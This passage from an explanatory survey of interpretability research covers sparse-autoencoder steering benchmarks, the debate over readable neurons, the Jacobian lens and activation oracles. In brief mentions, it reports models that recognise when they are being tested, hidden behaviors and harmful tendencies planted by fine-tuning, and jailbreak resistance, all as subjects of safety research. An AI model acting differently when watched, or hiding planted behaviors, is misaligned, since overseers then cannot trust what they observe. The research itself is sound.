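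Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, argued for continuing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. Each print statement gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

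Gao also wants researchers to use measurements, but he would measure understanding itself. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another replaces everything that should be irrelevant if a proposed circuit is correct, then checks whether the behavior remains. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Progress therefore means passing gradually stricter tests, but he worries that researchers have little incentive to attempt them, because a more rigorous result can look no more impressive than an earlier one.

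His evidence that progress is possible comes mainly from models trained to have few connections. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks out the indirect object of a sentence with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models, so the comparison does not show that anyone can explain an existing model as simply. Gao thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models, or that studying a fully interpretable small model would make the next one easier to study.

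One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the ambitious approach aims only to give better answers than simpler methods, the critic saw little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic approach. Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler methods may stop working if developers use a particular internal signal to train or select models, because that signal may no longer reveal the problem in the resulting models.

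Neither side accepts low reconstruction error or a plausible label as sufficient evidence. The DeepMind team would be persuaded if a complicated method beat simple ones on a task that matters, and it also counts correct predictions about a model's behavior as evidence. Gao would value a complete and faithful account of a small model even if it had no immediate use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind position, warns that a field that rewards only performance will keep any method that beats the baselines, whether or not it improves understanding. The DeepMind team agrees in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind, but thinks too many already do.

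## Does it make models easier to steer?

Steering a model means changing its behavior by editing its activations as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues hoped in 2023 that sparse dictionaries would make this easier by letting people turn a concept's latent up or down, without collecting examples or retraining the model. Some latents do work this way, but in large comparisons, asking for the concept in the prompt has worked much better.

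### Adding and clamping

Let *h* be the activation at one token, *d* the latent's decoder direction and *f* the latent's value there. The simplest edit adds the same multiple of the direction at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value *c* instead. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the SAE encodes the activation, the researcher replaces *f* with *c*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The researcher then adds the original reconstruction error back, to keep whatever the SAE missed. Everything except the edited latent cancels out, which leaves

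*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *f*)*d*

For example, let *d* be (0.6, 0.8) and compare a token where the latent is inactive with one where its value is 4.

| Latent's value | Activation | Add 5*d* | Clamp to 5 | Clamp to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1.5) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) | (2, −1.5) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (7, 6) | (4.6, 2.8) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Adding shifts both tokens by the same amount, while clamping shifts each only as far as needed to reach the target value. Clamping to zero suppresses the latent and does not change tokens where it was already inactive.

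### Choosing the strength

Researchers often set the strength of an edit as a multiple of the latent's highest value on ordinary text, then try several multiples, because too small an edit has no visible effect and too large an edit ruins the text. Large edits probably ruin the text partly because transformers rescale an activation before each layer processes it. If the activation has length 1 and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, rescaling shrinks the original content to about a tenth of its normal size, so later layers receive little except the steered concept.

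In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use a Gemma 2 latent for hair to show that the output depends on the steering strength. At a suitable strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it repeated the word "hair" over and over.

The right steering strength also differs between latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested 100 latents related to refusal at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points ranged from 2 to 10 for 88 of the latents. The other 12 never produced that increase, even at a coefficient of 20. The researchers discarded about 24% of the outputs at that layer as degenerate, for example because one token repeated more than 15 times in a row.

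### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration of steering with an SAE came from Anthropic in 2024. Researchers clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering with latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias also changed the model's answers in ways that matched the latents' descriptions.

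The researchers picked these examples from dictionaries of up to 34 million latents and tuned the steering strengths by hand. The examples show that some latents can steer a large commercial model in a recognizable way, but not how many can or whether another method would have worked better.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 synthetic examples.

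To test steering, the group had the model answer ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score the method. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

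score = 3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. In Jørgensen and Hansen's later experiments, for example, a model steered toward alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added advice to drink responsibly. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 1.5. When a model steered toward China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer scored zero, despite a full rating for the concept.

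The table gives averages over the four sites. Detection scores measure how well each method separates texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
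| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Even this simple method beat the SAEs on both tasks. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored below 0.2 on both.

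The benchmark helps SAEs by using only concepts with a matching latent, but hurts them when the latent's published description is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result, since many describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But choosing latents with labeled examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

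### Why a good detector can steer badly

Linear probes had the same problem in a more extreme form. For example, suppose one number in the activation is a concept's strength plus the text's formality, and another is formality alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the concept's strength exactly, so a probe should learn the direction (1, −1). But the concept's own direction is (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) adds the concept and also makes the text less formal.

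An SAE partly avoids this problem because it detects with one direction, from the encoder, and steers with another, from the decoder. A correct decoder direction can still steer badly if the latent records what the model has just read and later layers do not use it to choose words. Arad and her co-authors tested for this by listing the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If *r* is that token's rank among the model's *V* possible tokens and *p* is its probability, the score is the increase in

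(1 − *r*/*V*)*p*

In both Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. A layer 8 latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". The hair latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. A description based on the texts that activate a latent is therefore a poor guide to what the latent will do.

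### How much of the gap did better selection close?

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These increases close about a third of the gap to AxBench's prompting scores at layer 20 and about an eighth at layer 31.

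Even those fractions are probably too high. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the prompting scores cover all the concepts. The two studies also used different judge models and combined the ratings differently. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer, but Arad's group first averaged each rating over a concept's answers, which can raise the result but never lower it. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, another does the reverse, and both get full marks on everything else. Each answer scores zero, but averaging first gives 1.2. This may help explain why even the group's unfiltered scores were well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140.

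Jørgensen and Hansen's better labels made the selected latents perform about as well as LoRA on several forums. That would close a little under half of the original gap, but prompting also improved with their simpler labels. They present tuning each latent separately as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more answers per strength. Their method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

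There is less evidence that newer SAE designs help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs at six levels of sparsity to compare interpretability with steering performance. Jørgensen and Hansen report that it found some correlation between the two, strongest for sparse JumpReLU dictionaries, but sparsity made little difference in their own experiments.

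Another approach is to steer with many latents at once, which could recover concepts that the dictionary has split. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) started with the latents that best separated labeled examples and added others with similar directions. Across two models and three tasks, including sentiment and detoxification, this raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. The best SAE methods beat a difference-in-means vector on five of the six combinations of model and task. But these methods needed labeled examples, and Liu, Wang and Zou did not compare them with prompting.

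The best AxBench scores of 2026 come from methods that learn from prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) recorded how a steering prompt changes a model's activations and trained small edits to reproduce those changes. They found that prompts change some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their best method, A-PSR, therefore sets the strength of its edits separately for each token, and it edits every layer.

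| Method, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B | Score |
|---|---|
| SAE latent, AxBench | 0.191 |
| SAE latents with high output scores, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 |
| One learned direction, added equally at every token, Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.903 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 |
| A-PSR, every layer, Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.120 |

The method that scored 0.903 makes the same kind of edit as adding an SAE latent's direction, so editing one layer with one fixed direction can steer well. The low SAE scores must therefore come mostly from the directions and how researchers choose them. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) found the same weakness on a smaller scale. It tested SAE steering on ten concepts at seven strengths, and only one concept scored above zero at any strength. Latents may be more useful as a space to search in. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization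 on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusted latent values by gradient ascent and scored slightly higher than the same kind of search on raw activations (0.950 versus 0.907 in one category).

### What else changes

A-PSR's lead over prompting shrinks when side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on both Gemma 2 models and measured 11 kinds of side effect, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and fluency. Every activation method that added more of the concept than prompting also did more damage on average. In one test on the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the rating for addressing the instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

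The single-latent SAE method raised the overall score by less than 0.1 points, so the group left it out of that test. Yang and colleagues used one steering strength for all concepts, which particularly disadvantages latents that need different strengths.

Steering with one latent can have side effects because latents' directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one also adds 3 units along the other. Khan and colleagues found that latents with close neighbors needed less strength to increase refusals, perhaps because the neighbors also promoted refusal. The same overlap would cause unwanted changes when the neighbors represent something else, but the researchers did not measure these changes.

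Steering can badly damage a model's general ability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three candidate reasoning latents in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Random guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so the two worst edits probably kept the model from giving a usable answer in many cases. When O'Brien and others (2024) amplified refusal latents in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini, the model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on general benchmarks.

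Steering may be easier when the target is narrow. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in code.

### Removing knowledge

Suppressing latents could in principle make a model unable to use dangerous knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and two small Gemma models. Clamping biology latents to zero had little effect, but clamping a single latent to a negative value could remove some of the knowledge with few side effects outside biology. Suppressing many latents covered more topics, but its side effects were at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method.

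Setting a latent to zero may be too weak because other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE misses, still carry the same information. A negative value can counteract that remaining information, but it also pushes the activation outside its normal range. Even a successful edit blocks the knowledge only while the edit is applied. The weights don't change, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit.

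### What this means for the goal of 2023

In 2023, researchers hoped that finding a concept's latent would also let them control the concept. In practice, they have to test each latent's effect on the output, and this testing and tuning takes up much of the labor that an unsupervised method was meant to save. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, call steering with them "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

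Editing activations has a clearer advantage over prompting when a prompt would defeat its own purpose. For example, telling a model to stop suspecting that it is being tested would itself suggest a test. This applied when Anthropic edited Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, although SAE latents worked no better than a simpler direction there.

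## Does superposition need to be resolved at all?

Sparse dictionaries became popular because a model's own neurons seemed too hard to interpret. If the neurons are interpretable, researchers could study them directly and avoid training a dictionary, along with its reconstruction errors and misleading latents. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish the view that neurons are hard to interpret, argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

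### Cars, cats and dogs

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature as a combination of unrelated neurons, for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

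Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, describes what Cammarata thinks these neurons do. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, while round shapes push its value the other way. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera and feed both car and dog circuits. Researchers had studied them with synthetic images optimized to activate each neuron, and the optimization kept producing dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

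Other neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, especially in the last layer, where researchers could interpret almost none. Cammarata blames the architecture. He trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things into the same neuron, the small versions should have had more of these mixed neurons.

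According to Leiphone, he also cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These experiments remove some well-known evidence for superposition in vision models. They are a weaker test of the theory itself, because the toy models predicted superposition only for rare features, and curves are common in images. A classifier for about 1,000 categories also has far fewer rare concepts to store than a language model does.

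Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it grows offshoots, which can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so this explanation is convincing only when someone has observed the intermediate stages. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way. Even when the explanation is right, predicting when the neuron will fire still requires knowing all of its offshoots. Bricken and colleagues had also already shown another alternative to superposition, in which training can favor a neuron that fires for two unrelated features simply because this improves the model's predictions.

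### How readable are neurons in language models?

The MLP neurons in most current language models can take both positive and negative values. Each neuron has two input directions, *g* and *u*, and one output direction, *w*. For an activation *h*, it computes

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

and adds *aw* to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate and the second can have either sign. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and judges them separately.

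In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, sometimes with minor variations. About 7% do two related things, and the group could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference. For example, one tool looked only at the preceding text, which made a neuron for the *Titanic* appear to have unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

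Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. Counting poles can also miss superposition. If a neuron's positive pole stands for one thing and its negative pole for something unrelated, both poles would pass the audit even though the neuron stores two features in one dimension, as in the first section's example with A and B.

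*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks contain many groups of neurons called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always active. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range, therefore seem to account for most of its effect on the model's output.

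A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If loss falls with the twentieth root of training compute, roughly as early scaling studies suggested, training the model with a little over half the compute would produce about the same rise.

The group then traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the others. Research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the group tested these in three ways:

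- From the description, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- After removing a neuron, the group replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired.
- The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

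The second test is the most informative because it measures whether a description captures the parts of the neuron's behavior that the model depends on. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description that is too broad will seldom match it by accident. Even 95% accuracy can mean many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495.

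Shone and Dunlap (2026), at another laboratory, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining neurons' outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention that name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

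### What the critics say

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical responses to the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

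Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He does not consider his findings a full solution, and he concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion study, which appeared after these comments, partly answers Potts's objection by testing its descriptions with experiments. It does much less to answer Hilton's, because describing neurons one by one doesn't explain how they work together.

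A more specific objection comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

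| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

By comparison, the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active latents per token, but it lost much more of the model's computation. A dictionary therefore gives a short, incomplete list of what is active, while the list of neurons is nearly complete but too long for anyone to read.

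inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's figure. The original test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that neurons looked selective largely because the router sends each expert similar tokens. They have not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire studied.

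The results may also depend on the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability most in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. If descriptions fitted to ordinary text failed on these inputs, the neurons would be harder to interpret in those situations.

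### Do clean neurons rule out superposition?

Even if every MLP neuron had one clear function, features could still overlap in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons. Superposition can therefore occur without polysemantic neurons. The rotated pair in the first section showed the opposite case, polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features, so it has to be assessed separately in each space.

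For example, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, according to inneratom-ai's figures. Each neuron writes along its own fixed direction into a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, so there are about 250 neurons per dimension. If most of these neurons had distinct functions, the stream would receive far more kinds of information than it has dimensions, and many of the neurons' directions would have to overlap. Cleaner neurons would therefore strengthen the case for overlap in the stream.

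Superposition also requires that a decoder can recover the features, which is less certain here. The model needs about 286,000 active neurons per token, and no practical decoder could recover that many independent values from 5,376 numbers. Many neurons may contribute to the same feature, in which case the stream holds fewer features than there are active neurons. Later layers may also use only a small part of what earlier ones wrote.

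Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position that fits both sets of evidence. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. The work of correcting those errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are neurons, although such counts depend on the threshold.

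On this view, superposition would still make it harder to trace circuits from neuron to neuron. Neurons are connected through the same narrow residual stream as latents, so interference weights like those that Turner and colleagues found would connect unrelated neurons too. Describing a model by its neurons also leaves out what attention heads compute.

Neurons can still be useful without a complete circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Like SAE latents, neurons are therefore usually worse detectors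 than trained classifiers when good labels are available, but they need no dictionary.

### The Jacobian lens

Another way to avoid learning a dictionary is to use the model's vocabulary, whose entries already have names. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found, for each token, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

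A small change to the activation *h_ℓ* at layer *ℓ* affects the final activations at that position and all later ones. To a first approximation, these effects are given by a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. The group averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h_ℓ*

The model already has a matrix *W_U* that converts a final activation into a score for every token, so each row of *W_U J_ℓ* is a direction for one token. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. To read an activation, the lens applies *J_ℓ* in place of all the later layers and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

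The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these directions overlap and an activation has many possible decompositions. To choose one, the group assumes sparsity, as in an SAE. They search for the combination of at most about 25 directions, with no negative weights, that comes closest to the activation. The J-space, as they call it, is the set of all activations that such combinations can produce.

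To test whether the model uses a direction, the group swaps two concepts. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is

3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + (0, 0, 2) = (3.3, 0.4, 2)

The swap exchanges the 3 and the 0.5 and leaves the last part unchanged, which gives (2.3, 2.4, 2). Measuring how far the original activation points along "ant" would give 2.3, mostly because the two directions overlap. Solving for both strengths together removes this interference, but not interference from a third concept.

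Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. After the group replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6.

The group also tested how much of a concept's effect passes through the J-space. One experiment prompted the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Another used questions whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For each concept, the group calculated a vector without using the lens, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the intended change.

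| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and about 10% to 15% in the second. A method that minimizes reconstruction error, such as an SAE, could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss the part that determines the answer.

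The small percentages make the result look somewhat more dramatic than it is. In the naming experiment, the group rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, which magnified the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the rest. The comparison therefore shows which direction is more effective for its size. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because it shows that the remaining part has almost no effect unless it can change the J-space. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so some effect is unsurprising. The two-step questions are a better test because the swapped concept is never the answer.

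The J-space also leaves out much of what a model does. When the group replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

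The lens can work without resolving superposition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their directions are a small, named subset of the model's overlapping features. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues observe that the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's content. Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

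Reading single directions may also be risky because a direction can have different meanings at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. These results matter for the lens, neurons' output directions and SAE latents. But an optimizer produced the vectors, so they do not show that a model's ordinary features behave this way.

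### Training models with few connections

Superposition would matter less if developers could train models that don't rely on it. Bricken's group had tried limiting how many neurons fire, but the neurons remained polysemantic. In November 2025, Leo Gao's group at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so this limit discourages superposition.

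To find a circuit, the group removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on a simple task. At the same level of general performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects that a quotation mark has occurred. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
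2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
3. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This includes the attention step that Anthropic's attribution graphs leave unexplained, and there is no dictionary or error node. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the group struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The approach largely avoids superposition by giving up the efficiency that superposition may provide.

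The group has tried to use sparse models to study existing ones by training maps between their activations at each layer. Early results were promising, but such a map has to translate overlapping features into separate units, as an SAE does. Errors in the map would limit how much researchers could learn about the existing model from the sparse one.

### Describing activations in words

Researchers can also train a language model to describe what another model's activations contain. One version, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation inserted into its input in place of a token. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. In a December 2025 study, Adam Karvonen and others found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the text the model was processing did not mention them. The oracles' training had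 not included activations from fine-tuned models. On four test tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as the other methods that use a model's internals.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions or labels because they learn by rebuilding an activation from its description. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) lists them and the Jacobian lens among the site's tools.

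Neither method requires anyone to separate the features first. The network that reads the activation can use many layers of nonlinear computation, so it could in principle separate features that a one-step SAE encoder would confuse. But its output doesn't show how it separated them, and its own activations may also be in superposition. Like a powerful probe, it could also infer something that the original model never worked out.

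Training of this kind can reward a false description. Suppose a model represents only that someone is a famous physicist. The description "Marie Curie" might make the activation easier to reconstruct than "a famous physicist" would, because the name implies many related details. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model represented Curie. To test that conclusion, researchers would have to edit the activation to remove any representation of Curie and see whether the model's answers changed, which requires knowing which part of the activation to edit.
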